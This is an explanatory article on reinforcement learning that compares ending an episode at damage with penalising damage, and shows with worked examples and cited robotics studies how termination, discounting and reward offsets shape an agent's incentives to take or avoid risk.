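# Ending an Episode or Penalising Damage: Effects on a Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Incentives and Value Estimates

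## Episodes, returns and value estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, reach and keep their balance, usually in simulation first. A trainer who wants the agent to avoid damaging the robot can end the current attempt, called an episode, as soon as damage occurs, or subtract a penalty from the reward and let the episode continue. Some trainers subtract a penalty and also end the episode.

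Recent robotics work uses both termination and penalties. *RoboStriker* (2026), a project on humanoid boxing, ends a training episode when the robot's pose collapses, for example when its base tilts more than 0.8 radians away from the reference motion. This is meant to speed up training and keep the robot out of unstable positions. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), a simulated robot arm has to reach a goal past two pillars. It receives a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, and the episode continues. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, an arm trained without an extra reward term for keeping its distance collided 100% of the time. *CLOT* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also includes penalties for unsafe behaviour and constraint violations in the reward for a humanoid that copies a human operator's movements.

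Some tasks leave little choice between ending an episode and penalising damage. A robot learning to fall safely and get up again has to hit the ground, so *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) ends an episode only when joint or root velocities exceed their limits, and relies on the reward for safety. *Learning to Recover* (2025), which trains fallen robots to get back on their feet, likewise penalises body collisions that could damage the robot's structure. But a penalty depends on measuring harm, and simulators can measure it wrongly. *SafeFall* (2025) penalises impact loads, and small overlaps between neighbouring parts of its simulated robot produced enormous contact forces with no physical counterpart, which the training code had to filter out.

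### States, rewards and the return

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto set out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that is relevant to the future. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

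In this model, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's own motors, linkages and sensors. A broken leg is therefore an event in the environment, and it affects what the agent learns only through the rewards and states that follow. A trainer who includes damage in neither the reward nor the rules for ending an episode is relying on damage itself to reduce later reward, which it may not do.

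Agents learn to maximise reward over time. The return Gₜ is the discounted sum of the rewards from step t onward:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹, so only the next reward counts when γ = 0, while a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value when γ = 0.99. As long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the return is finite even if the process never stops. The return also satisfies the recursion Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, which most learning methods rely on.

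An episode is one run of the process from a starting state to a terminal state, such as a single game or a single attempt to walk across a room. The environment then resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. Other tasks have no natural end, and Sutton and Barto call these continuing tasks. One of their examples is a can-collecting robot whose battery may run flat. If it does, the robot receives a reward of −3, someone rescues and recharges it, and the task continues.

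Their pole-balancing example illustrates the trainer's choice. A cart moves along a track and has to keep a hinged pole upright. The trainer can give a reward of +1 for every step without a failure and end the episode when the pole falls, in which case the undiscounted return is the number of steps until failure. Or the trainer can treat the task as continuing, with a reward of −1 at each failure and zero otherwise. A first failure at the tenth step then contributes −0.91 to the return at γ = 0.99, while one at the two-hundredth step contributes only −0.14. Both designs favour keeping the pole up for as long as possible, but only because the task offers no other reward. When there is other reward to collect, and some of it lies close to danger, ending the episode can lead to different behaviour from applying a penalty.

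### The two learning targets

The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from s when the agent follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Given the action values, an agent could improve its behaviour by choosing the action with the highest value. In practice, it has to estimate values from experience.

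It could wait for the end of each episode and average the returns it actually received. Most current methods learn from single steps instead, using the recursion above. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the target towards which the learning rule moves the estimate for s in two cases:

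- r + γV(s′), if the episode goes on;
- r, if the environment has ended it.

The target for an ongoing episode uses the current estimate V(s′) in place of future rewards, which is called bootstrapping. The terminal target omits this term because no rewards follow.

With a damage penalty c, a fixed amount subtracted from the reward when damage occurs, the trainer's options come down to this:

| What the trainer does at damage | Learning target for that step |
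|---|---|
| Nothing | r + γV(s′) |
| Subtracts a penalty | r − c + γV(s′) |
| Ends the episode | r |
| Does both | r − c |

The trainer chooses the size of the penalty. Ending the episode instead removes the agent's estimate of its future return, discounted by one step. The true value of that discounted return is what the agent loses by termination. Nobody sets this term directly, and it varies between states and changes during training.

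### Why a terminal state is worth zero

The theory of Markov decision processes assumes that the process runs forever, so the usual way to represent an ending is to add one extra state. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) explains that a terminal state can be interpreted as one in which every action leads back to the same state with a reward of 0. Such a state is called absorbing. In *Robot Learning Weekly Exercise 6*, Toussaint and Hönig (2024) have students derive the same construction. They call the extra state "nirvana", an inescapable state without reward that follows the last real one.

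Ending an episode is equivalent to moving into an absorbing state that gives zero reward forever. Suppose an episode gives a reward of 1 on each of three steps and then ends. At γ = 0.99, its return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. If the process moves into the absorbing state instead of ending, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and the return is still 2.9701. The absorbing state's value must satisfy V = 0 + γV, and for γ below 1 the only solution is V = 0. The target r + γV(s′) then becomes r, which is the terminal target. The same learning rule therefore applies whether or not the episode ends, with the terminal state's value fixed at zero by the designer.

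Counting zero reward after an episode ends is a modelling decision. When a real robot falls over, someone picks it up and it can collect more reward in the next episode. Leaving that later reward out of the return can change which policy is best. Toussaint and Hönig give a small example with two routes to a reward. The short route takes one step and gives a reward of a, and the long route takes five steps and gives a reward of b. Set a = 1, b = 2 and γ = 0.99. If the reward ends the episode, the short route has a return of 0.99 and the long route 1.90, so the long route is better. Now suppose the agent goes back to the start after each reward and the return includes all later laps. With the same routes and rewards, the short route has a return of 49.7 and the long route 32.5, so the short route is better.

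Software therefore has to record why an episode stopped. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning that reports termination and truncation as separate signals, which its predecessor had not clearly kept apart. Termination ends the episode, and the learning rule counts all later reward as zero. Truncation stops data collection, typically at a time limit, but the learning rule still counts the estimated value of the next state.

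In code, the difference between a termination and a truncation can be a single factor. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast GPU routines for reinforcement learning, multiplies the value of the next state by (1 − d), where d is 1 at a termination and 0 otherwise. At a truncation, it uses a continuation value that the caller supplies. A trainer who ends the run at damage but records a truncation therefore takes no future reward away from the agent.

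### The critic and its errors

Real tasks have far too many states for a table of values. A learned function, usually a neural network, estimates them instead. Researchers call it the critic, and in actor-critic methods it works alongside an actor, the part of the program that holds the policy. After each step the learning rule compares the target with the critic's estimate. The difference is the TD error (TD stands for temporal difference):

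δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

When an episode terminates, V(s′) is zero, so the TD error is δ = r − V(s). *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes the TD error as a measure of how much better or worse a transition went than expected. The learning rule shifts the estimate by a fraction α of the error, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ. The actor makes actions with a positive error more likely and those with a negative error less likely. A neural network usually learns the value estimate by minimising the squared error. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this amounts to assuming the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

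When damage is random, the variance of the return must be distinguished from the error in the critic's estimate of the mean return. More data should reduce the error, but it cannot reduce the variance, because the same policy starting from the same state will still collect different returns by chance. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. If that probability is in fact one half, and heads scores 1 and tails 0, the standard deviation of a single flip is 0.5 regardless of how many flips came before. The typical error in the estimated probability is 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000.

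Confusing uncertainty about the mean return with the spread of returns leads to bad decisions. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) considers an agent that explores by favouring actions it is uncertain about. Uncertainty about the mean return shrinks as the agent gathers data, so an agent guided by it settles on the best action. If the agent used the spread of returns instead, it would go on choosing the action with the noisiest outcome.

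For an average of n independent returns, the typical error is the standard deviation of the return divided by √n. A critic is rarely this accurate. Its targets include its own estimates, which makes them less noisy than complete returns but passes on any error in V(s′). If the fraction α stays constant, recent targets also keep a fixed weight, so the estimate keeps fluctuating. High variance in returns can therefore cause a lasting error in the critic's estimate, although the variance is not itself an error.

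### A running example

These effects can be calculated for a simple task in which the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step and the discount factor is 0.99. After each step, damage occurs with probability p, called the hazard. The trainer chooses whether damage ends the episode, brings a penalty or does both.

If p = 0 there is no damage and the reward of 1 arrives forever. The value V of the single state then equals the reward for this step plus the discounted value of being in the same state one step later:

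V = 1 + 0.99V, so V = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The first 100 steps supply 63.4 of that 100, and the first 500 supply 99.3.

A critic that starts from an estimate of 0 and replaces it with the full target at each update (α = 1) approaches the true value of 100 slowly. Its estimates are 1, 1.99, 2.97 and so on, reaching 63.4 after 100 updates. Every return in this version of the task is exactly 100, so the variance of the return is zero and the shortfall of 36.6 is entirely estimation error. The TD error at that point is only 0.37, because here it is always one hundredth of the true error: δ = 1 + 0.99V − V = (100 − V)/100. With a discount factor this close to 1, a critic's estimates can change very little from one update to the next while still being far from the true value.

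## What ending an episode costs the agent

Ending an episode changes the learning target from r + γV(s′) to r. If a trainer ends the episode at damage and leaves the reward alone, the target therefore falls by γV(s′), as it would with a damage penalty of that size. In the running example without damage, V(s′) is always 100 and γ is 0.99, so suddenly ending the episode would lower the target by 0.99 × 100 = 99.

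Nothing in the reward function shows this cost, so it is easy to miss. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, who trained small racing cars, call it the "hidden collision penalty". Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, traces it to the common assumption that a value of zero after the end is neutral. If every reward is positive, any state from which the agent could have carried on has a positive value, and zero understates it. The agent then learns to avoid the endpoint as though the trainer had penalised it. (With negative rewards, zero overstates the value and the agent learns to seek the endpoint.)

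The trainer sets one penalty c for every damage event, but what the agent loses from termination depends on how much reward it still had ahead of it. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step and finishes after a set number of steps. If the episode ends early, the agent loses 85.7 with 200 rewarded steps remaining, 4.9 with five remaining, and nothing on the last step. Near the end of such a task, termination alone gives the agent little reason to avoid damage.

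The amount an agent loses when an episode ends depends just as much on the discount factor, γ. With a reward of 1 per step and no hazard, the agent loses 9 in discounted future reward at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. Trainers usually choose γ to set how far ahead the agent should plan, or to keep learning stable. They may not notice that raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 also makes this loss about ten times as large.

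### Hazard as extra discounting

Now let damage occur with probability p after each step, and let it end the episode. The agent collects its reward of 1. With probability 1 − p it carries on, with γV still to come, and with probability p it gets nothing more:

V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, so V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

This is the equation for a task without damage, with γ replaced by γ(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and the value is 1/(1 − 0.9801) = 50.25, so the agent loses 0.99 × 50.25 = 49.75 in expected discounted reward when the episode ends.

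Damage on one step in a hundred halves the value of the task because a discount factor of 0.99 already weights future reward as if the episode had a 1% chance of ending at every step, and the hazard adds another 1%. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that, for any policy, discounting by γ gives the same values as not discounting and facing a probability 1 − γ of the episode ending at each step. They credit the result to Lattimore and Hutter (2011).

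The equivalence with a single discount factor holds only if the hazard is constant. If the hazard varies between episodes and the agent cannot observe it, surviving for a long time is evidence that the episode's hazard is low, so distant rewards should get more weight than any fixed γ gives them. Fedus and colleagues tested this in a small task where the agent chooses between several paths, with larger rewards at the end of longer paths. The hazard was random, with a mean rate of 0.05 per step. An agent with γ = 0.975 picked the right path but misjudged the paths' values. The mean squared error of the value estimates was 0.566 for the best single discount factor they tried, compared with 0.002 for a method that accounted for the uncertainty in the hazard.

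More often, the hazard depends on what the agent does. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) study episodes that an outside observer can stop, such as a passenger unhappy with an autonomous car's driving. The probability of a stop rises as the agent does more things the observer dislikes. One minus that probability then acts as a discount factor that varies by state.

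Tennenholtz and colleagues estimated this probability from past stops and included it explicitly in the value calculation. In their driving game, leaving that step out lowered the average reward from 8.7 to 6.9 when a simulated passenger stopped the car for collecting coins, and from 8.3 to 5.9 when a model of human supervisors stopped it. An agent could in principle learn the same discount from the terminations alone, but in this experiment it learned less well that way.

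### Matching the price with a penalty

A penalty without termination can produce the same value. If damage costs c and the episode goes on, then

V = 1 − 0.01c + 0.99V, so V = 100 − c.

A penalty of 49.75 without termination gives V = 50.25, the same value as termination without a penalty. The two match because termination gives V = 1 + γV − p(γV), where the last term is equivalent to a penalty of γV applied with probability p. Combining termination with the 49.75 penalty therefore penalises the agent twice and lowers V to 25.25.

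The match holds for one policy only. As the agent gets better at avoiding damage, its future becomes worth more, and so does what it loses when the episode ends. Suppose it starts out so clumsy that it suffers damage on half of its steps, and gradually improves:

| Hazard p under the current policy | Value with termination | Price of termination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | 9.08 |
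| 0.05 | 16.81 | 16.64 |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| 0.001 | 90.99 | 90.08 |
| 0 | 100 | 99 |

An agent loses the least reward from ending an episode when damage is most frequent. A beginner loses about two steps' worth of reward, while an expert loses nearly all the reward available in the task. A fixed penalty of 49.75 would be about 25 times the loss from termination at the start of this table and about half of it at the end.

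The critic adds a further delay, because a value estimate that starts at zero takes many updates to approach the true value. If each update replaces the estimate with the average target, the estimate for a policy whose hazard has already fallen to 0.01 is 9.15 after ten updates and 43.5 after a hundred. The agent's estimate of the loss at termination is 9.1 after ten updates and 43.1 after a hundred, compared with a true loss of 49.75.

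A neural network may also smooth out the loss of return across neighbouring states. Honda and colleagues computed returns from 3,456 simulated drives in two ways, either stopping the count at a collision or continuing it after the car had recovered. Far from collisions, the continuing return was about 26. Just before a collision it fell by about a third, whereas the return that stopped at the collision fell almost to zero. The critic trained on terminal targets did not reproduce that steep drop, so close to the wall its estimates of how much return the agent would lose in a crash were inaccurate.

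### A safe routine and a risky one

The future reward an agent loses when an episode ends determines which risks are worth taking. Suppose the agent has two routines. The safe one earns a reward of 1 per step and never causes damage, so its value is 100. The risky one earns x per step, with a 0.01 chance of causing damage at each step.

If damage ends the episode, the risky routine is worth x/0.0199. That exceeds 100 when x > 1.99, so the agent accepts a 1% risk only if the reward is almost double. If damage brings a penalty c and the episode continues, the risky routine is worth (x − 0.01c)/0.01, which exceeds 100 when x > 1 + 0.01c. With c = 1, the agent takes the risk for any x above 1.01, and c would have to be 99 to raise that threshold to 1.99.

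The penalty that matches termination is now 99 rather than 49.75 because the agent can always return to the safe routine, so it loses 0.99 × 100 = 99 when the episode ends. In the earlier example, the agent could not avoid the hazard, and its future was worth only 50.25. If a trainer kept the penalty of 49.75 here, the agent would take the risk for any reward above about 1.50 per step. Offered 1.60 per step, it would take the risk under the penalty but refuse it under termination.

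The threshold is the same if the agent takes the risk for a single step and then returns to safety. It gets x now and, with probability 0.99, the safe future, for a total of x + 0.9801 × 100. This again exceeds 100 when x > 1.99. In general, the extra reward has to exceed the hazard multiplied by the value lost on termination, which here is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99. An agent early in training whose critic values the safe future at only 5 would accept the same risk for any reward above 1.05. Under the fixed penalty, the threshold in this example stays at 1 + 0.01c throughout training.

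Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned goals, since an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This holds when the agent doesn't have to give up reward to survive. When riskier actions earn more reward, an agent that maximises its return will accept termination in exchange for reward at a certain rate, which is 1.99 in this example.

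A trainer who wants to rule out the risk can add a penalty c to termination, which raises the threshold to 1.99 + 0.01c. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for deterministic tasks with a limit on total damage. If the episode ends as soon as the agent exceeds the limit, and the final reward is low enough, the best policy is the one that earns the most while staying within the limit. Plain termination, with a final reward of zero, may not meet the second condition.

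Adding a penalty does not always help. When Tennenholtz and colleagues added a constant penalty at termination, their method's score rose from 9.7 to 11.8 in a simplified Space Invaders but fell from 8.2 to 5.1 in Breakout. These scores measure reward collected rather than harm avoided, so a more careful agent could score lower.

### Experience after damage

Ending the episode also stops the agent from collecting data on what happens after damage, so it cannot learn how to recover. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stubborn*, ran into this problem while training a humanoid robot to copy recorded motions. Such training usually ends the episode once the robot strays too far from the motion, so the robot rarely practises getting up. They instead ended the episode with probability 0.005 at each step the robot was outside the limits. At 50 steps per second, this gives it four seconds on average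 to recover. By the argument above, it also multiplies the discount factor by 0.995 while the robot is outside the limits, so the agent loses far less future reward than if the episode ended at once.

Yang and colleagues then gave the simulated robot 40 hard pushes during a dance. The policy trained with immediate termination resumed accurate tracking after 55% of them, compared with 90% for the policy trained with random termination and 97.5% for a third policy, trained with a fixed allowance of 200 steps outside the limits. Forty pushes during one dance are not enough evidence to tell which of the two lenient rules is better, but both did much better than immediate termination.

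However, leniency also let the policy avoid difficult motions. With the fixed allowance, it sometimes stood still during a difficult part and then resumed copying. When Yang and colleagues entirely removed termination for straying, the average error in body position rose from 48.9 to 56.3 millimetres, and the policy seemed to favour easy, stable motions over the ones it was supposed to copy. An agent may not learn the hard parts if failing at them has no consequences.

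These experiments changed both what the agent loses when an episode ends and the data it collects. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects. Its navigating robots could continue in the same scene after one collision and were reset only at the next, but the learning rule still treated every collision as terminal. Success in an unfamiliar environment rose from 74% to 80%, so the additional experience was useful by itself. With 50 collisions allowed per episode, however, the robots did worse than with immediate resets, apparently because they filled their training data with near-identical failures.

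Missing experience can hold back learning even when the agent doesn't need to learn how to recover. Sun and colleagues let an agent move at random through a maze bordered by lava. The agent visited much less of the maze when touching the lava ended the episode, which they call "limited state visitation". Under this condition, a standard learning algorithm performed poorly when every episode began at the same spot. An agent with a memory of its recent steps did much better.

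### Counting damage more than once

Damage that ends the episode can count only once in a return, while a penalty can count many times if the episode continues. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) lets simulated cars continue after a crash, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. Without discounting, a car that reaches the goal gets a return of 0.25 if it crashes once and −0.5 if it crashes twice. The penalty therefore makes two crashes worse than one, which is impossible if the first crash ends the episode. But a car that crashes once on its way to the goal still gets a higher return than one that stays put.

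Ending an episode at the first damage event limits damage to one event per episode, but not over a whole training run. At a hazard of 0.01 per step, an agent suffers about 100 damage events in 10,000 steps whether damage ends the episode or is penalised, and this total falls only if the agent's behaviour changes. With termination, the events occur in about 100 separate episodes, and a person or machine has to reset the robot after each one.

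### When to end the episode and when to go on

Termination suits damage that is final, and tasks in which a good policy would never cause damage. In those tasks, the agent gains little from learning what to do after damage, and it can use its time to learn about situations that matter. Sun and colleagues quantify this benefit for deterministic tasks in which an agent that enters the forbidden states cannot get back out. If 400 of 1,000 states are forbidden, a learner without termination forgoes, in the worst case, at least 1.66 times as much reward as it would need to with termination.

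Their experiments with simulated walking robots support this. Two algorithms learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode. Sun and colleagues also ended episodes at the first unit of damage in tasks that allow some, including one that allows 25 units per episode. This still gave high reward and low damage. They note that it can fail when a task cannot be done without some damage.

A penalty without termination is better when the robot will have to keep operating after damage in real use, or when contact is part of the task, as it is for the robots that practise falling in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*. A penalty also suits harm that comes in degrees, since the trainer can penalise a hard impact more than a scrape. The right size is hard to choose because it depends on how much reward the agent could otherwise get. If the penalty is too small, the agent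 will accept damage in exchange for other reward.

Trainers can also use different rules in different episodes. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking*, start about 15% of their simulated robots in random, unstable poses and give them three seconds to get up before the usual rules for ending an episode apply. For the rest, those rules apply from the first step. On motions involving ground contact, the success rate was 90.1% with this scheme and 70.5% without it. On other motions, the scheme made almost no difference. It also included an upward pull that helped the robots stand early in training, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the three-second delay alone.

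## Reward offsets and agents that seek or avoid the end of an episode

An agent has a reason to avoid termination only if it expects the rest of the episode to bring positive reward. A trainer can unintentionally change that expectation by adding the same constant to every reward. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has two exercises on this reward offset, and the answer for a task that never ends differs from the answer for an episodic task such as running a maze.

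In the endless task, an offset of κ (kappa) adds κ + γκ + γ²κ + … = κ/(1 − γ) to the return, whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.99, an offset of 1 raises every value by 100, and the best policy stays the same. In an episode that ends after N steps, the sum has only N terms:

κ(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) = κ/(1 − γ) − γᴺκ/(1 − γ).

The term κ/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy. The term with γᴺ depends on when the episode ends, and is equivalent to subtracting γκ/(1 − γ) from the episode's last reward. At γ = 0.99, adding κ to every reward is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 99κ for ending the episode, or a bonus of 99|κ| if κ is negative.

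Subtracting 2 from every reward in the running example gives the agent −1 per step instead of 1. Continuing forever now gives a return of −100, while ending the episode on this step gives −1. Ending the episode avoids a discounted future return of 0.99 × (−100) = −99, so the agent gains 99. If damage ends the episode, the agent will seek damage. A penalty on termination prevents this only if it is greater than 99.

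Smaller offsets change how much risk the agent accepts. The table uses the earlier choice between a safe routine, which earns 1 per step, and a risky one, which earns x per step with a 0.01 chance of damage that ends the episode. The trainer adds the offset to both rewards.

| Offset | Safe reward per step, with offset | Value of the safe routine | Price of termination | The agent takes the risk if x exceeds |
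|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 200 | 198 | 2.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 1.99 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −2 | −1 | −100 | −99 | 0.01 |

With an offset of −1, the agent ignores the damage and takes whichever routine gives more reward per step. With −2, it takes the risky routine even when the safe one gives almost one unit more reward per step, because the risky one has a 1% chance of ending the episode. If damage instead brings a penalty c and the episode continues, the offset adds 100κ to the value of both routines, so the threshold stays at 1 + 0.01c.

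An offset is also harmless when the agent cannot influence the length of an episode. If every episode lasts 200 steps, the offset adds the same amount to every policy's return. An offset is likewise harmless when the software records a time limit as a truncation.

### Alive bonuses and step costs

Trainers often add offsets on purpose, such as a step penalty, which is a negative offset that makes the agent hurry. In a maze with a reward only at the exit and no discounting, a slow route earns as much as a quick one, and a penalty of 1 per step makes the shortest route the best. But the penalty also gives the agent a reason to end the episode in other ways. Suppose the exit is 30 steps away and gives a reward of 10, and a pit one step away ends the episode. Walking to the exit gives a return of −20, and falling into the pit gives −1. The reward at the exit would have to be more than 29 for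 the agent to prefer the exit to the pit.

An alive bonus is a positive offset added to the reward on each step on which the agent has not failed. It is common in walking and balancing tasks, where the reward also includes penalties for effort. An untrained agent that moves a lot but makes no progress collects mostly penalties, so without a bonus it may do best to fall over at once. If the other rewards average −1 per step, a bonus slightly above 1 makes staying up better than falling. A single penalty for falling would have to exceed 99 to have the same effect.

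Where failure is the only way an episode can end, a bonus of b per step and a termination penalty of 99b rank all policies identically. The rankings can differ when an episode can also end in success, because the bonus discourages success as much as failure. A bonus of 0.2 per step is worth 20 if the agent collects it forever, so a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode is not worth reaching. A trainer can instead penalise only falls, which leaves the goal's reward unchanged.

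Too large a bonus also makes an agent avoid risky but rewarding actions. Suppose walking earns 1 per step with a 0.01 chance of ending the episode, while standing still earns nothing and is safe. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of b per step, walking is worth (1 + b)/0.0199 and standing still is worth 100b, so standing still is worth more once b exceeds about 1.01.

### A pendulum and a swinging robot

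Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, plotted how negative rewards and termination combine badly in the simple task of balancing a simulated pendulum upright. The penalty at each step is the square of the pendulum's lean plus the square of the motor's torque. The controller applies a torque of θ times the lean, and θ is its only adjustable number, so one curve can show the average penalty for every possible controller, computed from ten starting angles.

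Without termination, the best controller had θ at about −0.1 and pushed back against the lean. The curve had a second dip near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs down without torque. Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the lean exceeded 2 radians, so that the pendulum could no longer hang down. A new dip appeared at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over, ending the episode and stopping further costs. Balancing was still the better policy, but a learner that started near the new dip could settle there.

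An alive bonus removed the dip, and so did replacing each cost term x with the reward e⁻ˣ, which is always positive. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest termination with positive rewards as a default because it leaves no bonus to tune. However, when they optimised sequences of torques for the pendulum directly, the search progressed more slowly with these rewards than with the original costs.

Kobayashi tested how the sign of the reward affects learning agents. In the simulated double pendulum, an agent must keep two hinged links upright, and rewards are normally positive. Kobayashi made them negative by subtracting 10, the largest possible reward, from each, and trained 12 agents for 2,000 episodes under each condition. With the usual terminal value of zero, an algorithm based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO) averaged 5,501 with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones, measured on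 the original scale. An algorithm based on soft actor-critic (SAC) averaged 8,662 with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones.

Kobayashi writes that the offsets should not change the optimal policy. That is correct if the future after a fall still counts, but setting the terminal value to zero excludes it. After the subtraction, even perfect balancing earned no more than 0 per step, and a fall ended the losses. The agents that fell at once had probably found a good policy for the problem as implemented.

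Kobayashi's remedy replaces the zero with a deliberately low estimate. At termination, the learning target becomes r + γV(s′) − U, where V(s′) is the critic's estimate for the final state and U is a nonnegative deduction. The deduction is larger when the last two states have very different estimated values or when the last reward is inconsistent with those values, and it shrinks to zero once the agent settles into a steady state. With this target, the PPO-based algorithm averaged 8,003 with positive rewards and 6,020 with negative ones, while the SAC-based algorithm averaged 9,358 and 8,132, respectively.

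Part of that improvement comes from no longer setting the value after a fall to zero. When Kobayashi treated the fall as an ordinary step, with no deduction, the SAC-based algorithm still averaged 6,443 with negative rewards, although the PPO-based one averaged only 61. The deduction is called intentional underestimation, but it does not guarantee an underestimate. In the running example at −1 per step, suppose the critic gives every state, including the damaged one, its correct value of −100. The deduction is then zero and the target is −1 − 99 = −100, the same as for carrying on, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek damage but has no reason to avoid it either.

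Kobayashi tested each method on a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. The robot had to swing as widely as possible with all its joints moving together. The reward was always negative, and the episode ended when a motor overloaded, defined as drawing more than 1 ampere on two successive readings. With a terminal value of zero, the agent learned to overload its motors as quickly as possible. An agent that treated the overload as an ordinary step kept repeating it, because the reward did not depend on current. Only the agent with the deduction learned to swing. Kobayashi ran only three trials of each method, but the failures were the ones expected from the arithmetic.

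### An offset as a weight on survival

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, express the effect of an offset as a probability. Their derivation again treats discounting as random stopping, here by a clock that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, whatever the agent does. Counting from step 0, it stops at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. This is the discount on that step's reward, multiplied by 1 − γ. So if T is the step at which the clock stops, then

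(1 − γ)V = the expected reward at step T, counting zero if the episode has already ended.

Now add κ to every reward. The reward at step T rises by κ if the episode is still running and by nothing if it is over. The expected reward therefore rises by κ times the probability that the episode is still running:

(1 − γ)V(with offset) = (1 − γ)V + κ × Pr(the episode is still running at step T).

A constant offset therefore acts as a weight on the probability of survival. In the running example with a hazard of 0.01, that probability is 0.01/0.0199 = 0.5025, so an offset of 1 adds 50.25 to the value. Milosevic and colleagues also withhold the reward for the step on which the episode ends, which would lower the probability to 0.4975. They state the identity for positive offsets, but the algebra also holds for negative ones, which put a negative weight on survival.

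The size of the offset can determine which of two policies is better. Suppose a fast policy earns 1 per step with a hazard of 0.01, and a careful policy earns 0.5 per step with a hazard of 0.001, giving survival probabilities of 0.50 and 0.91. Without an offset, the fast policy is worth 50.3 and the careful one 45.5. Each unit of offset adds 50.3 to the fast policy and 91.0 to the careful one, so the careful policy is better for any offset above about 0.12.

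Milosevic and colleagues arrive at the identity from a constrained problem, in which the agent has to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its survival probability above a chosen level. The standard method replaces the constraint with a bonus equal to a fixed weight η times the survival probability. By the identity, this is the same as adding η to every reward. A trainer who picks an alive bonus is therefore choosing the weight on survival without knowing what survival probability will result. With the two policies above, a bonus of 0.11 gives a survival probability of 0.50, a bonus of 0.12 gives 0.91, and no bonus gives a probability in between.

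A trainer's reward formula may already include a weight on survival. Suppose the reward per step is 1 − f, where f is the agent's effort, between 0 and 1. In an endless task, the 1 would not affect which behaviour is best. If failure can end the episode, the agent maximises its survival probability minus its discounted effort, so the 1 acts as a bonus for staying alive. With a reward of −f, the same agent would have an incentive to fail, because failing would end the penalties for effort.

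### Rewards learned from demonstrations

In imitation learning, the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, and the trainer may not notice whether the reward is positive or negative. Adversarial methods train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward is a function of D. Two common choices, −log(1 − D) and log D, both increase as the agent comes to resemble the expert. But −log(1 − D) is always positive and works as an alive bonus, while log D is always negative and works as a per-step penalty.

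*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An agent can instead step back from state 2 to state 1. It gets almost no reward for that step, which the expert never takes, but it can then collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 again. With the positive reward and γ = 0.99, this detour increases the agent's discounted return if the move from 1 to 2 gives more than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. With an ideal discriminator, the move gives 63% of that reward.

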